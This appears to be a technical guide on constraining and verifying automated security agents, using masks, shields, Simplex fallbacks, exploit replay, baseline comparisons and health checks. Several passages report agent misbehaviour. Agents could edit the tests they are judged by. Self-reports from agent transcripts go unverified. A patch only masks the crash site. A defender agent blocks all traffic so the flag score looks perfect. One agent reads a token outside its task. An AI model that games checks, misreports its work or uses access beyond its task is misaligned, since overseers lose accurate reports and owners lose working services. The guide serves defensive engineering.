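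The agent doesn't learn from masking that a barred action is bad, because the mask replaces the action's score with a constant and leaves the learning algorithm nothing to adjust. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training therefore punishes a permitted action with a poor result more than it punishes an invalid one. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agents' average score on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17. In games of at most 200 steps, the agents made about 150 invalid choices of which unit to move.

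The mask therefore has to stay on while the agent is in use. Keeping the only copy in the agent's own software is risky, because an update that drops the mask would make the barred actions available again. The wrapper can also apply the same rule to whatever action the agent submits.

### Shielding

A mask based only on the current state can permit an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Shielding addresses this by planning ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for reinforcement learning and illustrated it with a water tank.

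The tank has a capacity of 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 95 litres, the level could reach 101 before the valve can close, with maximum inflow and no outflow. A check on the next second alone would miss this, since the level could reach only 97 by then. The shield bars opening the valve above 93 litres, the highest whole-litre level from which three seconds of maximum inflow would still leave the tank below 100.

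Software works out such limits before the agent starts. It needs a safety rule in a formal language and a simplified model of how the system can respond to each action. It combines them into a game in which the system's environment makes the worst moves that the model allows. The software then finds W, the set of states from which some sequence of actions always avoids a violation, whatever the environment does. In state g, after observation l, the shield permits these actions:

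allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

δ is the state that follows action a. The game for the water tank has 602 states, and the software built the shield in less than a second.

Suppose the photo service must always have at least one server running, and the model allows for one unexpected failure at a time. A check that only counted running servers would let the agent restart two of the three servers at once, since the third would still be up. The shield would block this because the third might fail during the restarts.

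A shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, much like a mask. It can also be placed after the agent, where it replaces only unsafe choices. If the agent submits a ranking of actions instead of a single choice, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

The guarantee covers every action the agent could choose, however badly it has learned, but Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the model includes everything the real system can do. If the model leaves out a shared power supply that can bring down all three photo servers together, the shield may permit a restart that takes the site down. Under their construction, the shield no longer has to prevent anything once the system does something the model excludes. On a production system, the wrapper should treat such an event as an alarm and stop the agent. The shield also needs accurate observations,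 which an attacker who controls a server may be able to falsify.

#### Shielding in training and in use

If the shield is active during training, the agent can explore without breaking the rule. In a simulated driving task, an unshielded agent still hit walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. These were small simulated tasks for which the researchers could write a suitable model.

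When the shield replaces an action during training, the designers can either penalize the action the agent proposed or give that action the reward the replacement earned. With the second method, the agent's best strategy may still include unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Penalties don't guarantee that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions either, so Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to stay on after training in both cases.

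Engineers can also add a shield after training, and the agent needs no information about it. This is useful when they cannot retrain the agent, but it gives no protection during training. The agent may also keep proposing an action that the shield replaces each time, in which case it can act safely but make no progress on its task.

### The Simplex architecture

A shield corrects single actions, while the Simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering, temporarily replaces the learned controller with a simpler one. Crenshaw (2008) dates the design to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. The architecture combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them.

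In some tasks, the monitor can check the complex program's answer directly. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program is allowed to rearrange the items but not to change, add or delete any. If it finishes on time and the list is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise, a slow, verified program sorts the list.

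Because a command to an aircraft has no such test of correctness, the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the command may run, even though nobody knows whether it is a good one. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has new, complex main flight software and a second controller based on the older 747. Under the main software, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range the second controller can stabilise.

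The switching limit has to lie inside that range, because a trusted controller can't help once the system is beyond recovery. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) calculated the limit for a balancing pendulum. A wheeled robot's surroundings are too varied for such equations, so for the robot they set an envelope of limits, which can cover speed and distance from obstacles. The photo service is more like the robot. Engineers might transfer control when fewer than two servers are healthy, but they would have to choose that number from experience.

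*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies the design to reinforcement learning, and its decision module also returns control to the learned controller once the system is safe and stable. But Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different limits for switching to the fallback and switching back. The photo service might switch to the fallback when fewer than two servers are healthy, and switch back only after all three have been healthy for ten minutes.

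The fallback also has to suit the emergency. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that takes over an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground, using a fixed manoeuvre of a roll followed by a pull upwards. For a software service, the natural fallback is to stop making changes, but during an attack this may leave the web shell in place. A better fallback might be a tested script that takes the upload page offline and leaves the rest of the site running.

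### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used several of these ideas on working equipment. In 2016 it introduced software that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that Google had since let the software adjust the cooling at several sites by itself.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how software from Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind chooses actions for cooling data centres. Every five minutes, the software takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The software drops actions in which it has low confidence and checks the best remaining ones against limits set by the operators. It sends the resulting action to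 the data centre, where a local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out.

Operators can end AI control at any time, and the site then returns to its ordinary rules. This resembles Simplex, in which a conventional controller is ready to take over. Google also confined the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. By Google's own figures, energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Its post doesn't report how often the local system rejected an instruction or operators took back control.

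Sources disagree about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because the system may have used predictive control, in which software predicts the effects of possible actions and selects the best. Google's description fits predictive control at least as well as reinforcement learning. The local check would work the same way for either, since it examines only the instruction that arrives.

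The survey does classify a later project as reinforcement learning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at two commercial sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The survey distinguishes that project's limits on actions from its limits on future sensor readings. Software can guarantee a minimum water temperature setting by never sending a lower value, but it can only predict whether a room's temperature will be within its limit in an hour. The learned controller met the comfort limits about as often as Trane's existing one.

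### A validity checker for simulated network defence

In network defence, the agent also faces an opponent who reacts. CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator for this problem, originally trained only attackers and crashed if an agent submitted an invalid action. Kunz and colleagues built wrappers around it to train defenders too. Their defender can reset a machine, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. The wrapper checks each action before it reaches the simulator and would reject, for example, an attempt to reset a machine that is already offline.

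The paper gives two accounts of how the wrapper handles an invalid action. In its description of the defender, the wrapper does nothing and returns a penalty, but in its results, the wrappers replace invalid actions with randomly chosen valid ones. A random replacement does little harm in a simulator, but on a production network it could shut down a healthy service.

The checker would still let the defender reset too many machines, and only the 5,000-point penalty discourages this. A wrapper for a live network would refuse any reset that left less than 60% of machines available.

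### Sentinel-RL

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system for security teams that combines reinforcement-learning and language-model agents. A reinforcement-learning policy investigates alerts about attackers who use stolen accounts to move between machines. One language model explains the findings to a human analyst, and another, the critic, checks that the evidence supports them.

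The policy has only five actions. Four look up information, such as firewall records, and the fifth ends the investigation with a verdict. A mask blocks the verdict until the policy has evidence from at least two sources. None of the five actions changes the network, so the policy cannot directly isolate a machine.

The paper describes stricter controls for containment, which comes afterwards. On its own, the system may take only reversible measures, such as ending a user's session. It first tries each measure on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, to check whether the measure would, for instance, cut off the only server that translates web addresses. Irreversible measures need a person's approval.

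The tests cover much less than the design:

| Part of the system | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| Alert when one machine makes 25 logins in ten seconds | Measured: 2.3 seconds on average in 50 trials with artificial events |
| Verdicts on attacks | Measured: precision 0.91 and recall 0.87 on eight days of recorded traffic |
| Time from first warning to explained recommendation | Measured: median of 6.3 seconds in 100 trials |
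| Critic | Speed measured, accuracy not reported |
| Mask requiring two sources | Described, with no separate test |
| Restriction to reversible measures | Described only |
| Trial on the digital twin | Described only |
| Rollback script for every measure | Described only |
| Switch back to rule-based monitoring | Described only |

At a precision of 0.91, about one in eleven reported attacks was a false alarm, so the untested controls would matter in regular use. According to the paper's summary, the 6.3 seconds include human approval, but the paper's breakdown of that time ends when the explanation is ready and omits approval, the digital twin and containment.

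The paper also contradicts itself about whether a person must approve every change. In one passage, the system cannot change any infrastructure until a person approves, but in another, reversible measures run automatically once the critic has accepted them. An engineer building the system would have to settle this first, because in the second version the critic, a language model, makes the final check of the evidence before a live change.

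### From simulator to live network

Reinforcement-learning agents need so many attempts that engineers train them mostly in simulators. More realistic training is slow. Kunz and colleagues report that a single training run for a fairly small network took several days in CyGIL, which runs real attack tools on an emulated network. They also cite tests of CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, in which agents moved from a simulation to virtual machines with professional security tools. About a third of these transfers failed, even though the network had only three machines.

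Simulators also simplify what the agent knows and what its actions achieve. The defender that Kunz and colleagues trained receives a complete list of infected machines, which no real security team has. In CAGE Challenge 2, restoring a machine removes even an attacker who fully controls it, except on the machine where the attack begins. On the photo service, restoring from a backup made after the break-in could bring the web shell back. Agents can also adapt too closely to one opponent. Kunz and colleagues saw early signs that a defender trained against one type of attacker did poorly against another.

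Vallabhaneni and colleagues used recorded traffic, which is more realistic in some ways because it comes from a real network. Researchers can use such data to test whether a verdict is right, but not whether isolating a machine would have stopped the attack or sent the attacker elsewhere, because the attacker in a recording doesn't respond to the defender.

Masks and hard limits still apply when the agent has learned something false, as long as the wrapper reads the live state correctly. Shields and digital twins are more exposed to error because they rely on their own models. If the simulator and the shield both assume that a restart takes at most one minute, the agent may learn to restart servers in quick succession, and the shield will allow it. Engineers can reduce this risk by building the shield's model from measurements of the live system rather than copying it from the simulator.

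Operators can also run a new policy in shadow mode, in which it receives live observations and the wrapper records its choices without carrying them out. Vallabhaneni and colleagues designed their policy server to allow this, and Google's two years of recommendations served a similar purpose. Shadow mode shows what the agent would do in situations that the existing controls produce, but not how it would handle situations that its own actions create. Those appear only once the agent has some control, which is a reason to begin with a narrow range of actions.

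## How does the wrapper know that the exploit has been removed?

After the photo-service plan has run, the wrapper has to establish whether the attack is over. An agent that reports "exploit removed" could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test:

- The weakness is closed, so nobody can use the upload page to run a script on the servers. The wrapper tests this by repeating the attack in a harmless form.
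- The attacker's persistence is gone. Persistence is whatever an attacker leaves behind to regain access, such as the web shell, an extra login key or a scheduled task. The wrapper tests this by comparing the servers with a record of how they should look.
- Stolen credentials no longer work. The wrapper tests this by trying to log in with them.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Deleting the web shell leaves the upload page vulnerable, and even a perfect repair of the page doesn't invalidate a password that the attacker has already copied.

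### Replaying the attack

A proof-of-concept exploit is a minimal input or program that demonstrates a weakness. For the photo service, it could be a script that multiplies two numbers and prints the product. The wrapper uploads the script through the page and then requests the script's address. If the response contains the product, the server has run the script. A script that printed a fixed word would be a worse test, because a server that sent the file back as plain text would return the same word without running anything.

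The exploit has to work before the change and fail after it. If nobody has seen it work, it may be failing only because it contains a typing error. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that enforces this requirement. One agent attacks a program and another repairs it, and the repair cannot begin until the attacking agent has an exploit that works on the original program. In two of 101 cases the attacking agent never found one, and the system reported a failure instead of a patch.

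*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a third run, in which the software undoes the patch and checks that the exploit works again. This helps rule out coincidences, such as a colleague changing the firewall between the first two runs. All 23 patches in its small trial passed, but the results came from the agent's own transcript and nobody repeated the runs independently, so they have the same weakness as any agent's report on its own work. Undoing the patch on a production system would reopen the vulnerability, so the third run should use a copy of the system.

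An exploit also fails when the service is down. Suppose server 2 does not come back after its restart. The test upload times out, no product comes back, and a crude test records a success. Iranmanesh and colleagues avoid this by allowing three results for a program P and an exploit e:

EXEC(P, e) ∈ {REPRODUCED, BLOCKED, INCONCLUSIVE}

"Blocked" means that the exploit ran and had no harmful effect. A timeout, a failed build or a missing test file is inconclusive and earns no credit. The wrapper can therefore accept the claim that the weakness is closed only if

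EXEC(before, e) = REPRODUCED and EXEC(after, e) = BLOCKED

For the photo service, the wrapper can tell "blocked" from "inconclusive" by uploading an ordinary photograph just before and just after the exploit. If the photograph fails as well, the test has established nothing about the fix. (Whether the rest of the service works needs more tests, which the next section covers.)

An agent could also pass the test by tampering with it. *P2Patch* allows the repairing agent to edit only the program and the attacking agent to write only exploits. The controlling software takes a snapshot before each agent works and reverses any edits that agent wasn't allowed to make. A wrapper likewise needs to store its test files where the agent that proposes changes cannot edit them.

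### Why the replay belongs on a replica

The multiplication script is nearly harmless, but many exploits are not. An exploit for a memory error often crashes the program, so replaying it on a production server would cause an outage. Other exploits overwrite files. The wrapper should run harmful exploits on a replica, a copy of the system that serves no customers and has no route to the internet.

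A replica can differ from production in ways that matter. If engineers build it from the standard installation, it has the intended configuration and may lack changes that somebody later made by hand on a production server. It may also lack the cache or load balancer in front of the real servers, and it won't include anything the attacker changed. If engineers instead clone an infected server, the replica includes the attacker's programs and live passwords, so they have to isolate it strictly.

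These differences matter especially for web applications, where the server's configuration partly determines whether an uploaded file runs. *SlicePatch*, a paper on automatic repair of PHP applications, criticises methods that judge a patch without deploying and running it.

The photo-service wrapper can test on both the replica and production. It runs the full set of exploits on the replica before and after the change. Then it uploads the multiplication script to each of the three production servers and deletes it. This checks that the fix reached every server, which no test on a replica can do.

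### Fixes that block only one input

A fix can block the exploit the wrapper tried but leave the weakness open to a slightly different one. Iranmanesh and colleagues give an example from plexus-utils, a Java library used for tasks such as unpacking archives. If an archive contained a file named `../escape.txt`, the library would write it outside the target folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path begins with the target folder's path.

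The check stopped the reported attack, but it tested only whether a file's path began with the same characters as the target folder's path. If the target is `/tmp/x/target`, then `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` passes the check, so the library would still write a file into the neighbouring folder. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by adding a slash to the end of the target's path before comparing.

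The photo-service wrapper has a similar rule, which requires the file it removes to be inside the upload folder. If its engineers had written that rule to compare text, an agent could have removed files from a neighbouring folder called `uploads_backup`.

#### Attacking each patch in turn

Once a patch blocks the original exploit, *P2Patch* has the attacking agent try to find another exploit for the same weakness. If the agent succeeds, the new exploit is added to a permanent list of exploits that the final patch has to block, and the cycle repeats up to four times.

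In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found at least one more exploit after the patch had blocked the original, for a total of 68 further exploits. Eight runs reached the fourth round, and the agent found yet another exploit in four of them, so those four runs ended because of the round limit, not because the agent had run out of attacks. The software rejected exact repeats but did not check whether each new exploit was different in kind, so at most 41% of runs produced a distinct one.

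Iranmanesh and colleagues also wrote attacks that the agents never saw and used them to grade the final patches. Patches that an agent wrote in one pass blocked 78.1% of these attacks on average, and patches from the full cycle blocked 84.7%. Of the attacks that still worked against the official fixes, the one-pass patches blocked 42.1% and the full-cycle patches blocked 62.5%. The full cycle raised the average cost per case from $0.45 to $2.09, which is small compared with the cost of a second break-in. The main trials used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might write better patches at the first attempt.

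#### Variants and normal behaviour

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading it can be to check a patch against the original exploit alone. They gave 11 agents 213 faults in C and C++ programs, each with one input that crashed the program. They produced variants of each input by fuzzing, in which software repeatedly alters an input and runs the program on each version. Fuzzing guided to stay close to the original exploit's path produced a median of 33 new variants per fault, compared with 4 from fuzzing without that guidance. They also used harmless inputs to compare each patched program with a correctly repaired version.

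The three best agents and the weakest one scored as follows:

| Agent | Blocks the original exploit | Blocks the variants too | Keeps normal behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

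Counting a fault as solved when the original exploit failed inflated the 11 agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. The gap may be smaller for everyday faults, because Shen and colleagues chose faults whose cause is away from where the program crashes. They also moved the faults into newer code and rewrote the code around them so that agents couldn't reproduce a published fix.

The choice of faults targets the common shortcut of patching the code where a crash appears instead of fixing its cause. On an older benchmark, 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function that appeared in the crash report. In one case, the compiler for the Ruby language packed a program's arguments incorrectly, and a later component crashed when it read them. The agent added a check at the point of the crash but did not fix the compiler. The reported crash stopped, but a similar instruction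 still crashed the program, and other inputs silently produced wrong answers.

The photo-service equivalent would be a rule that blocks the address of `beach-0417.php`. It would pass a test that replays the attacker's request, but the attacker could get around it by uploading the same shell under another name.

#### Patches that reject valid input

In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different test. When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test of what the program should now do with the dangerous input. Yu and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities with such tests and ran three repair systems on them. Of 2,952 patches that blocked the exploit and passed the project's existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests.

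One of the vulnerabilities was in PHP's `range` function, which crashed on the call `range(9.9, '0')`. The call is legitimate and should return a list of ten numbers, counting down from 9.9. An automatically generated patch stopped the crash by rejecting the call with an error. An exploit test would record "blocked" for both this patch and the developers' correct one.

The study tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which date from 2025, so the percentage may not hold for current models. But for 28% of the vulnerabilities, every patch that passed the basic tests was wrong. In these cases, a wrapper that asks the agent for several patches and keeps whichever passes would still keep a wrong one, because the tests don't catch the errors.

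BountyBench is a 2025 benchmark built from vulnerabilities for which companies had paid outside researchers. It counts a patch as successful only if the exploit now fails and the system still passes a set of invariants, which are checks that it continues to do what it should.

#### Tests that reject good fixes

A test can also be too strict and reject a fix that works. *PatchEval* (2025), a benchmark for repairing real vulnerabilities, revised some of its exploit tests in July 2026 because they required one particular fix and rejected others that worked. For the photo service, a test that passes only if the upload page refuses a script would reject a fix that accepts the file but never runs it. The wrapper should test for the harmful effect, which here is the product coming back.

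Human developers write incomplete fixes too, as the plexus-utils case shows. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, cites research by Li and colleagues that found about 12% of security patches were defective. Roughly 7% did not fully fix the vulnerability, and 5% introduced a new one. The methods differ, so these figures can't be compared with the failure rates above, but they are a reason to apply the same tests to a person's patch as to an agent's.

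Testing variants of an exploit gives stronger evidence that the defect is gone, but doesn't prove it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch may pass exploit replay, the project's tests and fuzzed variants even though an attacker can still reach the defect by another path. The wrapper can truthfully record only that a given list of inputs failed on a given date. It should keep every exploit that has ever worked and rerun them all after later changes.

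Engineers can choose better exploit variants by asking what the fix depends on. The photo-service fix stops scripts from running in the upload folder, but they may still run elsewhere. The most useful variants therefore try to place a file outside the folder or upload a configuration file that turns script execution back on. Trying another hundred file names inside the folder would be less useful.

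### ClearView: testing patches on a running program

Automatic systems were testing their own patches on running software long before language models could write patches. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim et al., 2009) describes ClearView, which repaired Windows programs without their source code.

ClearView observed a program in normal use and learned invariants, such as the range of values a variable takes. When a monitor detected an attack, ClearView looked for invariants that were false during the attack. It generated candidate patches that forced one of those invariants to be true and applied them without restarting the program. It kept observing the program and discarded any patch that failed to stop the attack or caused damage.

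An outside red team wrote ten exploits for a web browser protected by ClearView. ClearView blocked all the attacks, and for seven of the ten exploits it produced a patch that let the browser survive the attack and process later inputs correctly. The red team also tried and failed to trick ClearView into adopting a harmful patch.

ClearView's criterion was essentially the one BountyBench uses, except that it checked for continued normal operation instead of a written list of invariants. ClearView also had monitors that could detect an attack inside the program as it happened. The photo-service wrapper has no comparable monitors, so it may not detect a second web shell that the attacker planted before the fix and has not used yet.

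### Searching for persistence

A successful replay test doesn't show what the attacker did after getting in. In one simulated break-in in *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker entered through a database that required no password and wrote a login key into the administrator's account. The attacker then installed a program that mines cryptocurrency, a scheduled task, a script that ran at every login and another that ran when the machine started. The security software raised two alerts, both about the attacker's remote connection. Putting a password on the database would have closed the weakness, but the attacker's login key would still have worked.

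#### Comparing with a known-good baseline

The most systematic search compares the server with a known-good baseline, a record of its state from before the break-in. The baseline lists a fingerprint of every system file, along with all accounts, login keys, scheduled tasks and services. The wrapper makes the same list for the current server and finds what was added, changed or removed. Each difference needs an explanation, such as a software update on a known date.

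Details of the comparison matter, and the break-ins that Wang and colleagues staged show why:

- An attacker overwrote an existing script that engineers used to deploy their application. A search for new files would have missed this, so the wrapper has to compare the content of old ones as well.
- In the database break-in, the attacker forged the date on the mining program. File dates are therefore poor evidence, and the wrapper should compare fingerprints.
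- Another attacker installed a library that the system loads into other programs as they start. Such a library can hide files from the commands that would list them, so it is safer to examine a copy of the disk from a clean machine.
- On a Windows server, an attacker left a trigger inside the database that ran whenever somebody logged in to it. A comparison of files alone could easily overlook it.

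The baseline must date from before the attack and come from somewhere the attacker could not reach. For the photo service, engineers could use the original installation and their own configuration records. Comparing the three servers with one another is quicker, but it would miss a login key that the attacker had added to all three. The upload folder can't have a fixed baseline because customers add pictures to it all day, so the wrapper needs a rule instead, for example that every file must either decode as an image or be on a short list of permitted scripts. This rule is weaker than comparing fingerprints because a file that decodes as an image can still contain a hidden script.

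#### Why a rescan is not enough

A simpler method is to run a malware scanner again and accept a clean result. Wang and colleagues tested a production scanner on the same disks as the agents. It scored 43.6% for finding malicious files, processes and network connections, but only 2.1% for finding persistence. The scoring also required supporting evidence and an explanation of the cause, so a scanner that only lists its findings could not get full marks. Still, discovery was worth one of the three points, so a score of 2.1% means the scanner found very little. Scanners recognise known malicious files, but a login key or a scheduled task looks the same whether an engineer or an attacker created it.

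#### SecRespond: agents on compromised machines

Agents did much better than the scanner but still missed a lot. *SecRespond* tested 23 models on ten compromised cloud servers. Each agent received a copy of the server's disk and a security product's alerts and scan results, and had to report what happened and write a clean-up plan. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions could trigger an alert, and an agent would find traces of the rest only by searching the disk.

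Models scored an average of 75.4% for finding the intruder's files, processes and connections, and 58.8% for finding persistence. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 72.4%, which combines 79.0% for detection with 65.7% for planning. That score covers nine servers, because the model refused to work on the tenth. No model both detected the full compromise and planned a complete repair on any server.

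Every model was better at finding problems than at planning how to fix them. The gap was as wide as 34.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5, which scored 70.7% on finding problems and 36.0% on planning fixes. The plans often began with a correct step, such as ending a malicious process, but left out others, such as changing leaked passwords. They rarely included a check that the fix had worked. If the wrapper ran only the tests an agent proposed, it would often run none, so engineers have to attach the tests to each typed action in advance.

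Wang and colleagues also gave some models written instructions based on how professional responders work. Claude Opus 4.7's score for finding persistence rose from 68% to 88% with these instructions, and its planning score for persistence rose from 49% to 75%. But the detection score of another model, GLM-5.1, fell by 12 percentage points on one server. They suggest that the attacker had left traces outside the listed categories and that the model stopped searching at the end of the list. A comparison with a baseline is less exposed to this problem because it shows differences even in categories nobody thought of.

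These results come from written plans that nobody carried out. A correct plan could still fail on a live server, and an agent that saw the results of its first steps might correct a bad plan. Three language models graded the reports. On a sample of 60 grading points, their marks were within one point of a human expert's 98% of the time, so the grading is probably a smaller source of error than the choice of ten servers.

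### Testing stolen credentials

A web shell runs as the web server's account, so the attacker could read any file that account can read. For the photo service, that probably includes the database password and the secret key the application uses to sign login cookies. The wrapper should treat every such secret as stolen, even if the logs don't show that the attacker opened the file. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, and an attacker can search just as widely.

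After an engineer or a typed action has replaced a secret, the wrapper tries to log in with the old one, which should fail. The wrapper should also check that the old secret worked before the change, since otherwise it may be testing the wrong secret, and that the new secret works afterwards, since every login fails when the database is down. The wrapper needs its own stored copy of the old secret for these checks and never shows it to the agent.

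Changing a password does not always end sessions that are already open, so the wrapper also tries a login cookie issued before the change, which the application should now reject. It has to repeat the attempts on every server that checks the credential, since a server that missed the update may still accept it.

Even if a login with the old credential is refused, the attacker may have used that credential to create a new one while the old one still worked. Only the comparison of accounts and keys can find the new credential, and the comparison has to include accounts at outside providers, such as the company that stores the photographs.

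Sometimes the stolen secret is itself the weakness. On one of the Windows servers in SecRespond, a downloadable backup file contained the key that the application used to sign data. The attacker used the key to sign a malicious request, and the server ran it. Deleting the backup file would keep others from finding the key, but this attacker already had it. To check that the exploit has been removed, the wrapper can sign a harmless request with the old key and confirm that the server rejects it.

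### A checklist for "done"

The wrapper also needs a rule for when the clean-up as a whole is complete. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, describe the progress of a clean-up with six yes-or-no values:

| State | True when |
|---|---|
| Containment | The attack can no longer spread |
| Assessment | The defenders know how far it went |
| Preservation | They have saved the evidence |
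| Eviction | The attacker has no access and the malicious processes have ended |
| Hardening | The same attack would not work again |
| Restoration | Services and users' access are back |

The clean-up is over only when all six values in the state are 1. This is stricter than using a score, which could let quick restoration make up for an attacker who still has access. The order of the steps also matters. In one of the example incidents, the responders copy an infected server's disk before wiping it, because they couldn't preserve its contents afterwards.

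Gao and colleagues use the list for planning. A language model reads the logs, estimates the six values and predicts how possible actions would change them. They report that recovery on recorded incidents was up to 23% faster than with leading general-purpose models, but this doesn't establish that their model judged the states correctly.

A wrapper can use the same list with two changes. It should set each value from a test instead of a model's estimate, and it should allow values to become false again, which the instructions to Gao and colleagues' model forbid. For example, if a scheduled task restores the web shell an hour after the wrapper removes it, eviction was true for at most an hour and is now false.

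### The photo-service tests

For the photo service, the tests could be as follows. The wrapper runs the first three on the replica and the others on the production servers.

| Test | Expected before | Expected after | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the multiplication script and request it | The product comes back | No product comes back | Hardening |
| Repeat with other script types and with a script inside a valid picture | Some versions run | No version runs | Hardening |
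| Upload a file whose name points to a neighbouring folder | The wrapper records the result | No file appears outside the upload folder | Hardening |
| Try to reach an outside address from the web server's account | The connection succeeds | The connection fails | Containment |
| Compare the evidence copy of the shell with its fingerprint | No copy exists | The fingerprints match | Preservation |
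| Look for the shell on each server | Present | Absent | Eviction |
| Compare files, accounts, keys and scheduled tasks with the baseline | The shell and perhaps more | No unexplained difference | Assessment and eviction |
| Log in with the old database password | Accepted | Refused, while the new one works | Eviction |
| Present a login cookie signed with the old key | Accepted | Refused | Eviction |
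| Upload an ordinary photograph alongside each exploit | Works | Works; if not, the exploit test is inconclusive | Restoration, in part |

If a variant of the exploit already failed before the change, its failure afterwards is not evidence that the fix works. For example, a test that relies on a type of script the servers never ran would have passed without the fix. The test is still worth keeping because a later configuration change might make the servers run those scripts.

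Suppose the wrapper carries out the agent's plan exactly. The multiplication script no longer runs, the shell is gone, and the evidence copy matches. An agent that looked only at these results would report success.

Two other tests fail. The comparison with the baseline shows an hourly scheduled task that nobody at the company created, and the database still accepts its old password because the plan didn't include changing it. Eviction is therefore false, so the wrapper keeps the incident open and sends both results to the agent and to a person. The agent can propose a new password if the allowlist includes that action, but the allowlist doesn't include removing the task, so the person has to do that.

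The wrapper should also repeat the eviction tests later. Five minutes after the change, the shell would be absent even if the hourly task that restores it were still in place. Repeating the tests after two hours would detect the restored shell even if the comparison had missed the task, but only the comparison could find a monthly task in time.

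## How does the wrapper know that the service still works?

The wrapper uploads an ordinary photograph alongside each exploit, but this only shows that the upload page responds. Customers also need to log in, see their pictures and find their older albums, and a fix for the vulnerability can break any of these.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent attacked a virtual company network of 30 machines, each holding a flag, a hidden string of text that proves a break-in. With no defender, the attacker captured 20 flags. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended every machine, the attacker captured none, because the defender had set the machines' firewalls to drop traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. The experiment scored defenders only on flags, so a network that was probably useless to its owners counted as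 a complete success.

### Six layers of health check

A health check tests whether a service or one of its parts works. The simplest checks take seconds to write but reveal very little.

| Check | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The process runs | The web server program has started and has not crashed | A program that has hung or answers every request with an error |
| The component reports itself ready | The program has loaded its configuration and can, say, reach the database | Anything its programmers left out of the report |
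| Alerts are clear | No measurement has crossed a limit that engineers set in advance | Faults that have no alert, and a monitoring program that has stopped sending data |
| Real requests succeed | Customers' requests receive a success code | Wrong content sent with a success code, and features nobody is using just then |
| A scripted user journey completes | A test customer can log in, upload a picture, see its thumbnail and download the original | Anything outside the script, such as shared albums |
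| Stored data is intact | The existing photographs are still there and unchanged | Damage outside the sample, and data with no earlier record to compare |

Suppose the photo service does rely on a thumbnail script in the upload folder, so the agent's plan stops new thumbnails from appearing. The web server still runs and reports that it is ready, and no alert fires because none was set for thumbnails. Depending on its configuration, the server may refuse requests for the script and return an error code, which raises the error rate on real requests. Or it may send the script's text as an ordinary file with a success code, in which case a check that only counts codes misses the problem, though customers see broken images. The scripted journey catches both failures if it checks that the thumbnail decodes as an image.

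The wrapper should send its test requests from outside the server. In another trial by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the defending agent set one web server's firewall to drop everything before adding the exceptions, and locked itself out. The web program may well have kept running, and a check of its process would then have passed even though no request could get in.

To check stored data, the wrapper first counts the files. The plan removes one file, so the upload folder should contain one fewer than before, after allowing for customers' uploads and deletions in the meantime. A count reveals missing photographs but not damaged ones, so the wrapper also compares the fingerprints of a random sample with fingerprints it took earlier. If 1% of the photographs are damaged, the probability that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only one photograph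 in 10,000 is damaged, the probability falls to about 3%.

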